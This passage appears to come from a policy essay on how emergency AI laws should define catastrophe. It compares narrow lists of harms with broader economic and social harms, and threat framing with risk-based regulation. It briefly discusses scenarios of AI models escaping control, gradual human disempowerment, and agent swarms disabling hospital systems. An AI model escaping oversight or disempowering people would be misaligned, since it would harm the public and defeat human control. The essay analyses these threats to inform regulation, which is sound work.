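It may also be possible to keep the category rare without restricting the kinds of harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by scope and severity, calls them catastrophic when they affect roughly 10% of the world's population, and includes mass unemployment as an example. Ten percent is about 800 million people, so if "affect" means serious harm, very few events would qualify. A threshold that high would be useless for an emergency power, since it would exclude even the sixty-death attack. But it shows that a legislature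 can decide which kinds of harm count separately from how severe they must be. A legislature worried about dilution could admit economic harm only at a much higher level of severity than it requires for deaths.

### Why some AI researchers keep the list short

Several AI researchers and companies have defended a narrow focus since 2025. Their reasons are mostly about what one can analyse and have little to do with public attention.

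Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to explore how to quantify the risks from advanced AI. They covered threats involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, plus parts of the loss-of-control problem, but excluded job displacement and bias. In their view, the full range of AI risks involves too many interacting variables for current methods to handle.

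Fault tree analysis, an older method, shows why a precise starting point matters. Engineers in the nuclear industry begin with one specific undesired event, such as damage to a reactor core, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. When several failures must all occur, they multiply the probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one-in-ten chance that some group attempts an attack with a pathogen this year, a one-in-five chance that a model gives that group help it couldn't otherwise get, and a one-in-twenty chance that the group then succeeds. Multiplied together, these give a risk of one in a thousand. Someone who doubts the second figure can test it, for instance by comparing how novices do on a harmless laboratory task with and without the model. Nobody could start such a calculation for "harm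 to society", because there is no agreement on what would have to happen.

A developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a narrow definition in its policy. Its tests resemble OpenAI's, and it considers only outcomes for which it can define and simulate a threat scenario. The developer concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". This is a sensible way to allocate a safety team, although a company also has an obvious interest in limiting what it is responsible for.

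*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from safety engineering to frontier AI, describes the same practice less favorably. It explains that some definitions omit lesser harms to focus the analysis on specific hazards, but notes that misaligned systems could do a lot of damage short of catastrophe.

Another defence of a narrow definition is that nothing else matters as much as existential risk. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes this as a popular argument for the field to concentrate exclusively on existential risks, and rejects it. The argument might justify spending most of a budget on existential risk, but it doesn't show that a government should ignore everything else. It would also give little support to the American bills, whose threshold of fifty casualties is far below an existential catastrophe.

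All of these are reasons to limit a research project or a company's policy, and much of the opposition also concerns research or company policy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include every attempt to reduce harm from AI systems, including bias and economic harm as well as terrorism, and should judge each on its merits without drawing "arbitrary distinctions". They make a good case for a broad research field. But broadening an emergency power, unlike broadening a research field, lets officials suspend hearings in more situations. A legislature can reasonably accept their definition of AI safety and still want a much shorter list of harms in its emergency law.

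### Whether narrow triggers are easier to test

The researchers' concern with method also supports a separate argument for narrow triggers, that courts and experts can check whether officials have met them. A laboratory could refute the claim that a model helps novices make a known pathogen, but refuting the claim that a model has a significant impact on society would at least require a long argument about what counts as significant.

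Nuclear power offers an example of a testable standard. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must show that the risk of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. AI risk management, by contrast, relies on what they call a "loosely defined state or condition".

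But a short list doesn't produce numbers like these by itself. Jackson and colleagues say that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to its scenarios and no consensus on the best methods. Numbers also aren't the only way to hold someone to account. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed thresholds. It judges each site individually and mainly requires operators to show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably possible.

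Some broad harms are also easier to measure than narrow ones. Governments publish unemployment figures every month, but nobody can measure the probability of losing control of an AI system nearly as confidently. The hard part is testing how much of the job loss a particular model caused. Testability is therefore a better argument for requiring strict proof of causation than for excluding economic harms from the definition.

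### Agreement and restraint

Another argument for a narrow definition is that parties and governments can agree on it. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same list of routes to catastrophe, and that list overlaps with three of the four risks in Europe's Code of Practice.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also defines intolerable risks to include inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social norms, but studies a shorter list to limit its scope. According to the paper, most policies from developers and governments already include the categories on that list. The older arms control prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines are also narrow, since each covers a named type of weapon.

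This is decent evidence that governments can agree on a short list, but weaker evidence that they agree because the list is short. New York aligned its law with California's, so those two are hardly independent. Agreement between political parties is even harder to judge. The AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties, but they may agree only that somebody should have the power.

When two governments compare their lists of catastrophic risks, the list of risks they agree on can't be longer than the shorter of the two. This limit matters a lot for a treaty, or for a shutdown that needs several countries to cooperate, but less for a domestic law that one legislature can pass alone.

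The remaining argument is that a narrow definition restrains officials, and historical evidence supports Wæver on this point. He writes that those who administer a political order can easily use the security label for their own ends. During the Cold War, Western governments mostly reserved the label for military threats, because they had little fear of collapse from within. Eastern European regimes extended it to economic security and interference in their domestic affairs, and treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as potentially dangerous. Much of the diplomacy of the 1970s and 1980s was an effort to persuade them to apply the label to fewer things.

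An AI law could invite similar abuse on a smaller scale. If economic harm were enough for a shutdown order, an official could protect a favoured industry from a cheaper competitor by claiming to prevent a catastrophe. Under a list limited to weapons, crimes and escapes, the official would at least have to make a claim that the facts might contradict. But limits on evidence and duration also matter. A broad power that required compelling evidence and lapsed after two weeks might be harder to abuse than a narrow one that an official could use on a hunch and renew indefinitely.

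This argument is in tension with the one about dilution. People who want to restrain officials fear that the public will accept too many emergencies, while people who worry about dilution fear that it will accept too few. Eastern Europe's experience supports the first group. The regimes there used a very broad idea of security successfully for decades, and Wæver attributes its failure in 1989 to a loss of support and confidence within the ruling elites rather than to overuse of the word. But those governments could rely on military force, so their experience is a poor guide to a democracy that needs willing cooperation. The two views are compatible if officials abuse a broad power for years and the public then stops listening. Anyone who argues this needs to explain when the change happens, because until then a broader definition makes emergency measures easier to use.

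### Disasters that are not on the list

A narrow list can also exclude a disaster as sudden and deadly as the ones it names. Suppose an update causes a widely used medical model to miscalculate drug doses, and 5,000 patients die over a weekend. The harm is immediate and traceable to one model, and switching that model off would save lives. But the deaths didn't happen by any of the three listed routes, so they would probably fall outside both California's definition and the FRONTIER Act's. Medical regulators might have other powers to intervene, but there might be no such powers for a new kind of failure in a less regulated field.

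Part of the problem is that classical risk assessment, as Jackson and colleagues note, assumes one can broadly identify in advance how a system might fail. That assumption suits a reactor better than a general-purpose AI model. Rules also tend to follow accidents. Behrens and Özcan give the example of federal dams in the United States, which got safety guidelines only in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976.

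Even Walt gives an example of what a narrow focus can miss. He writes that the first generation of nuclear strategists concentrated on military balances and largely ignored other sources of international tension. They worked out in detail how to deter a Soviet attack without asking why the Soviet Union would want to launch one.

A legislature could reduce this risk by defining the harm narrowly without restricting how the model contributes to it. The trigger would still require mass death or physical destruction, a single incident and a material contribution from an identifiable model, but it wouldn't matter whether the model had helped with a weapon or miscalculated a dose. This definition would cover the hospital deaths and still exclude the lost wages. It would also restrain officials less than the list does, because they would no longer have to say which of three things had gone wrong.

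## The case for including societal, economic and welfare harms

A law that dropped the list of routes would cover the hospital deaths but not people who lost their livelihoods to AI. Supporters of a broader definition want to cover both, for three reasons. The moral reason is that equally bad losses deserve equal weight whatever caused them. The causal reason is that economic and social damage can lead to a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. The political reason is that a definition built around weapons and rogue systems leaves out the people AI has already harmed.

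### Equal weight for equal losses

If one patient dies of an engineered infection and another dies because an AI model miscalculated a dose, the loss to each is the same, and a government has as much reason to prevent the second death as the first. If its law counts only the first towards a catastrophe, the government ought to be able to explain why.

The difference between attacks and accidents can't justify the list. An attacker wrongs the victim in a way that an accident doesn't, which matters for punishing the attacker. But these laws are meant to prevent harm, and they already count mass deaths that an escaped model causes without any human intending them.

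The moral argument is harder to apply when the losses differ in kind. A loss of $300 billion in wages might mean that 30 million workers each lose $10,000 and fall behind on the rent, or that 300 million each lose $1,000 and postpone a holiday. Most people would think the first case far worse, and some philosophers deny that any number of small losses can outweigh a death. Under a definition that adds up dollars, the two cases count the same. To apply the argument consistently, a legislature would have to decide how badly off a person must become before the loss counts, and then count the people who meet that threshold.

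Some losses are also easier to repair than others. A government can replace at least some lost wages, but it can't bring back the dead. Giving repairable losses less weight is compatible with the moral argument, because that argument depends on how bad the loss is for the person, not on what caused it. The reduction would be smaller for workers who lost their homes or health before help arrived.

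The argument is therefore a good reason to count the hospital deaths, and a fair reason to add up the 200 suicides even though each was a separate incident. How well it supports counting lost wages depends on who loses them and whether anyone replaces them.

### How small harms could add up to a collapse

Researchers usually sort AI risks by how far the damage would spread and whether society could recover, which separates existential risks from social risks such as bias, misinformation and unemployment. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about existential risk, said in 2023 that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) objects in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this division ignores how social harms could turn into existential ones.

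She calls the usual picture the decisive hypothesis. In it, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, goes roughly as follows:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, none of which threatens civilisation by itself.
2. The disruptions spread through the links between markets, governments and armed forces.
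3. They make one another worse, and institutions become less able to repair the damage.
4. Eventually a modest shock, which a healthier society would have survived, sets off a chain of failures that nobody can stop.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of all wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and hackers can get into people's homes through their refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

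The cyberattack in this story would probably count as a catastrophe even under California's definition. A narrow emergency law could therefore allow an order against the model involved, but only at the last stage. The law would not address the earlier damage that turned a severe blackout into a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world economy was growing again by 2021, so it only weakly supports the claim that recovery would be impossible. A broader definition of catastrophe doesn't depend on that claim. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which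 the accumulated harm is catastrophic without being existential. A collapse that killed millions before people rebuilt would still far exceed every threshold in the American laws.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh calls this complexity an advantage because it directs attention to monitoring, early warning signs and critical thresholds. But she doesn't try to locate those thresholds, and she agrees that researchers still need ways to quantify how the harms combine. This is a reasonable research programme, but an official couldn't yet use it to show that a collapse was near.

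### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path to catastrophe that needs no final shock. Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think a larger reason is that these systems can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread them. Labour's share of American GDP, for example, has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

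If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. Each social system that becomes less responsive to what people want can make the others less responsive too. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an existential catastrophe even if no AI system had tried to seize power.

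Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today, perhaps because the government pays everyone an income, but they lose their say over where the economy is heading. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

Relative disempowerment is hard to write into a broader definition. Adding "economic losses above $100 billion" wouldn't cover it, because people might not lose any money. The definition would have to refer to the loss of human influence over institutions, which is much harder to measure than unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some indicators, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they list where the tipping points lie as an open research question.

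Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on people to notice what is happening and stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades. For the same reason, they doubt that governments, markets and culture would keep one another in check. They add that a remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost work, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes.

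In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. underestimate how hard people would fight back. He says the feedback loops in their scenarios only reinforce the danger, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. That is a little unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit et al. try to explain why resistance might fail.

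The main disagreement is about timing. Workers and voters have the most leverage early on, while employers and governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that growth and apparent prosperity could hide the change until that leverage is gone. This might happen if the gains were widely shared, but mass unemployment would be very hard to hide.

Jedlička thinks the course of AI will branch, reverse or jump, and that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off a sudden social upheaval. If he is right, a slow economic harm could produce an ordinary emergency, such as widespread violence, long before anything irrecoverable happened.

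Few people have estimated how likely this is, and the estimates are personal judgments. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction. Kasirzadeh claims only that her hypothesis is not inherently less plausible than the decisive one. At most, the causal argument shows that slow harms could plausibly become catastrophic. That justifies watching them closely, but it doesn't show that any particular wave of job losses is the start of a collapse.

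### The people already harmed

The political argument for a broader definition is that calling something a potential catastrophe attracts money, research and ministers' attention. If the term covers only weapons and models that escape human control, the problems of people who have lost their jobs, or whom a biased algorithm has passed over for medical care, may rank lower by definition. Governments may also consult experts on pathogens and cyberattacks but nobody who knows much about these people's situation.

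The UN Development Programme (UNDP) made a similar complaint about national security in its 1994 *Human Development Report*. According to E-International Relations' *Human Security at Twenty*, the UNDP objected that the potential for conflict between states had shaped the idea of security for too long. It proposed to protect people instead of borders, and called this human security. The term covered chronic threats as well as sudden, hurtful disruptions to daily life. *The global challenge of human security* (Sommaruga, 2004) lists its seven parts as economic, food, health, environmental, political, community and personal security. On this view, unemployment can make a person insecure, as an armed attack can.

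Critics said the concept of human security covered too much. Paris (2001), in *Human Security*, called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and thought it gave little help to policymakers who had to choose between competing goals. He suggested keeping it as the name of a broad area of research. According to Axworthy, Vollebæk and colleagues (2017), Canada and Norway tried to make it a workable guide to policy by concentrating on protecting civilians from direct physical violence, such as armed conflict and genocide. Lloyd Axworthy was Canada's foreign minister at the time, so he is describing his own policy.

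Owen (2004), in *Human Security*, reviewed 21 contributions to this debate and proposed a threshold-based definition as a compromise. In *Challenges and opportunities for defining and measuring human security*, he explains that the definition would include a broad range of threats, but only those that reach a certain severity. Famine would count as readily as war if it was severe enough, and only some human rights abuses would count.

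Owen's proposal answers the complaint about breadth quite well. It is less helpful with Paris's worry about priorities, because several harms may pass the threshold at once. It also needs a common scale for different kinds of harm, which the Delphi guide failed to provide for AI.

Slow harms also make the threshold difficult to set. A government will act late if the threshold applies to harm that people have already suffered, but if it applies to forecast harm, the government will have to rely on forecasts that experts dispute.

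The political argument is weaker against a short list in an emergency law, because a harm left off the list can still have its own regulator, budget and lawsuits.

### More things to protect, the same level of threat

Widening a definition can also mean protecting more things, such as an economy or a democracy as well as human lives. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, sets out when protecting such things would justify emergency measures. Unlike Wæver, she is concerned with whether these measures are morally right, and she adapts just war theory, which philosophers use to judge when a war is justified.

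Floyd's *Symposium introduction* sets out five conditions for starting:

- There must be a real and sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of something.
- That thing, the referent object, must be worth defending.
- Those who act must sincerely intend to protect it.
- They must expect to do more good than harm.
- Emergency measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

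The referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, can be an individual, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species. Floyd holds that human beings are valuable in themselves, while everything else merits protection only if it serves the basic human needs of physical health and autonomy. A regime that starves its people therefore has no claim to emergency powers to ensure its own survival. An economy that feeds millions of people might well have such a claim, but an industry that only wanted protection from a cheaper competitor would not.

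The threat and the referent object (the thing to be protected) have separate tests, so protecting more things needn't lower the bar for what counts as a threat. A legislature could decide that the labour market is worth protecting, but a two-point rise in unemployment still wouldn't threaten the market's survival. In *Just Initiation of Securitization* (2019), Floyd argues that only objective existential threats permit exceptional measures. The criminologist Ian Loader quotes her as saying that she set the bar high and that possibly no real case has met it.

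According to Law & Liberty's *Security's Mission Creep*, Floyd counts not only death but also "severe physically or mentally disabling effects" as existential, which could extend to profound threats to people's livelihoods. Wolfendale's *White Supremacy as an Existential Threat* argues that white supremacy meets Floyd's definition of an existential threat to African Americans. If she is right, a harm can qualify even though it is structural and people have lived with it for generations. Gradual disempowerment might also qualify, since a democracy in which voters no longer influence anything has arguably lost its essential character.

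Passing that test would still leave four others. A shutdown order over lost wages would probably fail the last one, because wage insurance or taxes would do more good at less cost. In *When is securitization morally required?*, Floyd adds that emergency measures become a duty only after other feasible, less harmful options have failed.

Loader doubts that conditions like these will guide officials during a crisis. Officials often deny that they are doing anything exceptional, even while they do it. A statute could reduce this problem by making the conditions legally binding and letting a court check whether officials met them, though perhaps only afterwards.

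### Whether bundling harms builds a coalition

Some campaigns go further than a broad definition and present many dangers as parts of a single one. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, call this macrosecuritisation, which means securitising a very large threat that serves as an umbrella for smaller ones. During the Cold War, for instance, governments treated dozens of local conflicts as parts of one struggle. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, describe a more recent example, in which climate change has led people on distant coasts to see Greenland's ice as a threat. A campaign about "AI catastrophe" could similarly connect redundancies at a call centre with an engineered virus.

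Such efforts have a poor record when they claim to protect all of humanity. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, examined three of them in his dissertation: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and efforts on AI since 2014. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes the dissertation's abstract.

Sears found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed. They could agree when their leaders saw the threat as one to humanity, but when leaders thought mainly about their own nations, they feared one another more than the shared threat. He traced these attitudes to the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of domestic groups, and the leaders' beliefs.

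Other scholars partly agree. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, also blames national-security thinking among rival powers for obscuring the danger that nuclear weapons pose to everyone. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agree that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed so far. But they find the existing explanations unconvincing and look instead at how people think about time when they are told that humanity's time may run out.

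Sears doesn't include the breadth of the category among his explanations. The atomic energy talks concerned a single technology and failed anyway, so a narrow campaign about AI could fail too. Breadth might still matter because a campaign that covers jobs, privacy and children's mental health can recruit unions, civil rights groups and parents who wouldn't join one about pathogens. But economic harms probably encourage leaders to think nationally, since a government that restrains its own AI companies may worry that the jobs and profits will go to a rival country.

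A broad coalition also has to agree on what it wants. The unions might want wage insurance, the parents might want age limits, and the biosecurity experts might want a power to shut models down. They could all sign a statement that AI threatens catastrophe, and they might jointly support a new regulator or slower development. A shutdown power would suit such a coalition much less well, because it does little for most of its members.

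The history of human security suggests that a broad category is more useful for gathering support than for deciding what to demand. The UNDP's version of the concept included almost everyone's concerns, but Canada and Norway narrowed it when they promoted it to other governments. In December 1997, governments signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned one type of weapon, the anti-personnel mine. This is only one case, and a ban on mines is easier to negotiate than a remedy for poverty, however security is defined.

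### Catastrophic harm and the need for emergency measures

Both sides of the debate tend to merge the claim that a harm is catastrophic with the claim that it calls for emergency measures, though either can be true without the other. The table shows whether each claim holds in several hypothetical cases, using the same severity threshold whatever the cause.

| Case | Is the harm catastrophic? | Would an immediate order help? |
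|---|---|---|
| A medical model's error kills 5,000 people in a weekend | Yes | Yes, if hospitals are still using the model |
| AI systems bring down a payment network | Yes, if it stays down long enough | Yes, if switching them off restores it |
| AI costs workers $300 billion in wages | Yes, if enough people are ruined | Very little |
| People gradually lose influence over institutions | Yes | Very little, once institutions depend on many AI systems |
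| A model escapes but has done no damage | Not yet | Yes, if anyone can still stop it |

The researchers who make the causal argument mostly don't ask for emergency powers. Kasirzadeh recommends coordinated emergency responses for decisive risks, but for accumulative ones she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and stronger democratic processes, although they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping disempowerment altogether. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise puts much of its emphasis on managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs.

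An emergency power could even make gradual disempowerment worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when people rely on the state to protect them from AI's effects on the economy or culture, the state gains power over them. Letting one official act without hearings would add to that power.

A slow harm could still justify urgent action if waiting would mean losing the chance to prevent it. Imminence depends on when that chance ends, which can be long before the harm arrives. Suppose a government were about to hand its police and army over to AI systems that no later government could remove. This month might be the last opportunity to prevent the worst consequences, even if they were twenty years away.

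Kulveit and colleagues think that disempowerment could become irreversible, so there may be moments after which people can't regain control. To base an order on one, an official would have to recognise it in advance and show that the particular decision would make the loss permanent. An obvious case, such as handing the army over to AI, might meet that standard. A company's decision to replace its accountants with AI almost certainly wouldn't, even if thousands of similar decisions together had the same effect.

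## The case for governing AI risk without emergency framing

Supporters of a narrow definition want the word "catastrophe" to stay powerful enough that people act when officials use it. Other scholars doubt that this power is worth protecting. If people came to see a dangerous AI model as they see a dangerous drug, as something that competent regulators have to monitor constantly, emergency measures would be harder to justify, which these scholars would consider progress.

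People can favour governing AI risk without emergency framing and still not think the danger is small. Airliners would kill far more people if airlines stopped maintaining them. Governments prevent this through routine licensing, inspections and crash investigations. For AI, the equivalents might include tests before release, security standards, audits, incident reports and liability for damage.

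### Threats, risks and ordinary problems

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, describes how politicians can treat a danger as serious without treating it as an emergency. They can present it as a risk by pointing to the conditions that make harm possible, rather than as a threat by pointing to a direct cause of harm. Corry calls this "riskification" and says it encourages long-term, precautionary governance.

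In the pathogen case, the direct cause is a group using a particular model, and a government can arrest the group or switch off the model. The conditions that make an attack possible include models that answer strangers' detailed laboratory questions and companies that sell synthetic DNA without checking the order. A government can work on those conditions without knowing who the attackers are, or whether there are any. It can take six months to consult people about a screening rule, because the rule can be useful without stopping anyone this week. But the work never ends, since somebody can always train another model.

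Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare threats and risks with ordinary politics, using a scheme that other researchers developed for climate policy. The last row of this table adds hypothetical AI examples.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people describe the issue | Something will directly harm a thing we value, and may destroy it | Certain conditions could lead to harm | We can measure the problem and adjust it |
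| Aim | Defend against the danger | Govern better and become more resilient | Get the most benefit overall |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs with other goals |
| AI example | Shut down a model that attackers are using | Test every powerful model for biological capabilities before release | Tax AI profits to pay for wage insurance |

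Governing AI as a risk differs from ordinary politics mostly in the safety margin. Suppose a model shows faint signs that it could help someone make a pathogen, but would also speed up a lot of medical research. In ordinary politics, a government would weigh the danger against the benefits, while a precautionary regulator might hold the model back even if the benefits probably outweighed the danger.

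People can describe a risk as existential and still ask for fairly ordinary remedies. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, warned that AI might endanger humanity's existence within our lifetimes. It recommended technical research and a prudent international regime, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that it invoked no extraordinary measures.

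Scholars disagree about how far this departs from emergency politics. Corry argues that riskification is distinct from securitisation, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat it as a milder form of securitisation. Thomas Diez and his colleagues, who study climate policy, think that talk of risk may produce "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency".

### What standing rules can do

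Emergency measures suit temporary dangers. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, such measures are temporary and defensive, while dealing with climate change requires permanent, transformative changes. AI poses a similar problem. A government could suspend one model for 90 days, but other companies might have built several like it by the time the order expired.

Emergencies can also distort a government's goals. Hulme (2019), writing about climate change, worries that declaring an emergency narrows policy to a few crude indicators. An official who judged success by whether a dangerous model was offline might pay too little attention to the hospitals that had been using it.

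Dutch flood protection shows how a government can manage a catastrophic risk without emergency framing. Floods could cover a large part of the country, but engineers can strengthen dykes without anyone first declaring an emergency. According to *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023), which draws on 19 policy documents and seven interviews, the country has a special law on floods, a commissioner to run the flood programme and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032.

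But these arrangements grew out of disasters. The Dutch began their great sea defences in the 1950s, after a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, and river floods in 1993 and 1995 revived the effort. Heat and drought have no comparable history there, and the same study found that they receive much less attention from policymakers and have weaker institutions. Sweden's government likewise began to treat adaptation to climate change as a matter of risk after extreme weather in 2005, according to a summary from the Stockholm Environment Institute.

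So a country may need a shock before it builds the calm, well-funded system that makes later shocks less frightening. This is a problem for anyone who wants to skip the emergency stage with AI, but it doesn't refute them. California passed SB 53 without a catastrophe, although that law is a much smaller undertaking than the Dutch flood programme.

### How American documents talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to find out whether American institutions describe AI as a threat or as a risk. They labelled passages in their 25 texts with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarisation". They drew the first codes from securitisation theory and added more after an initial reading. They then used Atlas.ti software to count how often each code appeared and to see which codes appeared together.

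Their clearest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress.

| Share of all codings in the document | Executive order (2023) | Commission report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The order mostly described dangers that agencies should manage over time. The commission wrote about China as a rival, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count 696 references to the country. They suggest that an institution's job shapes how it talks about AI. They also consider whether the party in power explains the difference, since most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term. They have too few documents to tell.

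The figures may reflect subject matter more than attitude. An executive order directs agencies, so it will naturally mention regulation, just as a commission on national security will mention armed forces. The corpus also includes a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which gives legislators nonpartisan analysis. "Militarisation" makes up 43.7% of that report's codings, four times the commission's share, but this probably doesn't reflect an equally large difference in support for extraordinary measures.

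The choice of texts also limits the findings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells picked government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They deliberately included texts that disagreed with one another, and two of the 25 had no security framing. But a sample chosen this way can't show how common such framing is. The press articles came only from CNN and the *New York Times*. The study is better evidence that both ways of talking exist than of how much either matters.

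Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should manage AI through conventional regulation and, over the long term, bring it into ordinary politics. They think this approach would last longer and make international agreement easier. Their word counts can't establish this, so the conclusion rests on their reading of the wider literature. They work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study and, judging by its name, has no obvious reason to play down the danger.

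Critics of emergency framing cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example of what ordinary politics can achieve. It made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, much as drug and aircraft companies have to. But because Congress hadn't passed a law, Biden imposed that requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A statute like California's SB 53 is a better model, since a new governor couldn't cancel it alone.

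Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first. If so, governments can adopt the lighter standing rules without emergency framing but may need it to introduce the heavier ones.

### Who gains power from an emergency

Critics of emergency framing also worry about who gets to declare an emergency. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Nathan Sears's proposal that governments protect humanity from extinction with the urgency they now reserve for national security. Hobson and Corry expect that powerful states would decide what humanity needs protecting from and what may be done to protect it, and that the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They add that people have often used violence in the name of humanity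 or civilisation, sometimes against those they refused to count as fully human.

If the United States bombed a foreign data centre, claiming that the model inside might escape and kill everyone, the claim could be sincere and even true. But the bombing would also protect the lead of American AI companies, and the other country would have no court that could test the evidence before the attack.

A narrow definition of catastrophic risk does not prevent a government from using an emergency to claim too much power. Human extinction is about the narrowest category of harm, yet it supports the largest claim to power, because the government can say it is acting for the whole species. A government that declared an emergency over lost wages would be less dangerous in this respect, because it could hardly say the same.

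Hobson and Corry describe a danger but don't show that any government has yet used AI in this way. Refusing to speak for humanity wouldn't remove a threat to it, though countering some threats may not require anyone to speak on its behalf. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, which also made everyone else safer. A government that secured its own companies' models out of self-interest might also make other countries safer.

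The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, worries that the more often people hear that AI may destroy them, the easier it becomes for a governor to use the broad state disaster laws described earlier against an AI company. Cato accepts that AI might cause a real emergency in rare cases, but wants legislatures to limit governors' emergency powers beforehand. Several states restricted those powers only after their governors had used them in response to COVID-19.

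Besides the independent findings and the vote within about 14 days mentioned earlier, Cato proposes the following:

- A rise in public anxiety wouldn't justify a declaration, and neither would an AI company's internal warning that no outsider had examined.
- A declaration would expire after a fixed period, and each renewal would need new evidence and another vote.
- Legislatures would list the powers available in an AI emergency. They would leave out the most sweeping, such as seizing property or suspending unrelated laws.

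The list of powers may be the most useful of these, because it works however broadly the law defines a disaster. If a governor declared an emergency over unemployment but could only order companies to disconnect compromised computer systems, the declaration would achieve very little.

The vote can be hard to arrange because many state legislatures meet for only part of the year. The Texas legislature holds a regular session only every second year, so a governor might have to call a special session during a crisis. Cato's rule about internal warnings could also cause problems, because for some hours a company's own engineers may be the only people who can tell that a model has escaped.

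### When ordinary procedure is too slow

An obvious objection is that some AI incidents would be over before ordinary procedure had begun. At a conference that Cato describes, an employee of an AI company speculated that swarms of AI agents could take hospital systems offline. A regulator who first had to publish a draft rule and invite comments would act too late to help the patients.

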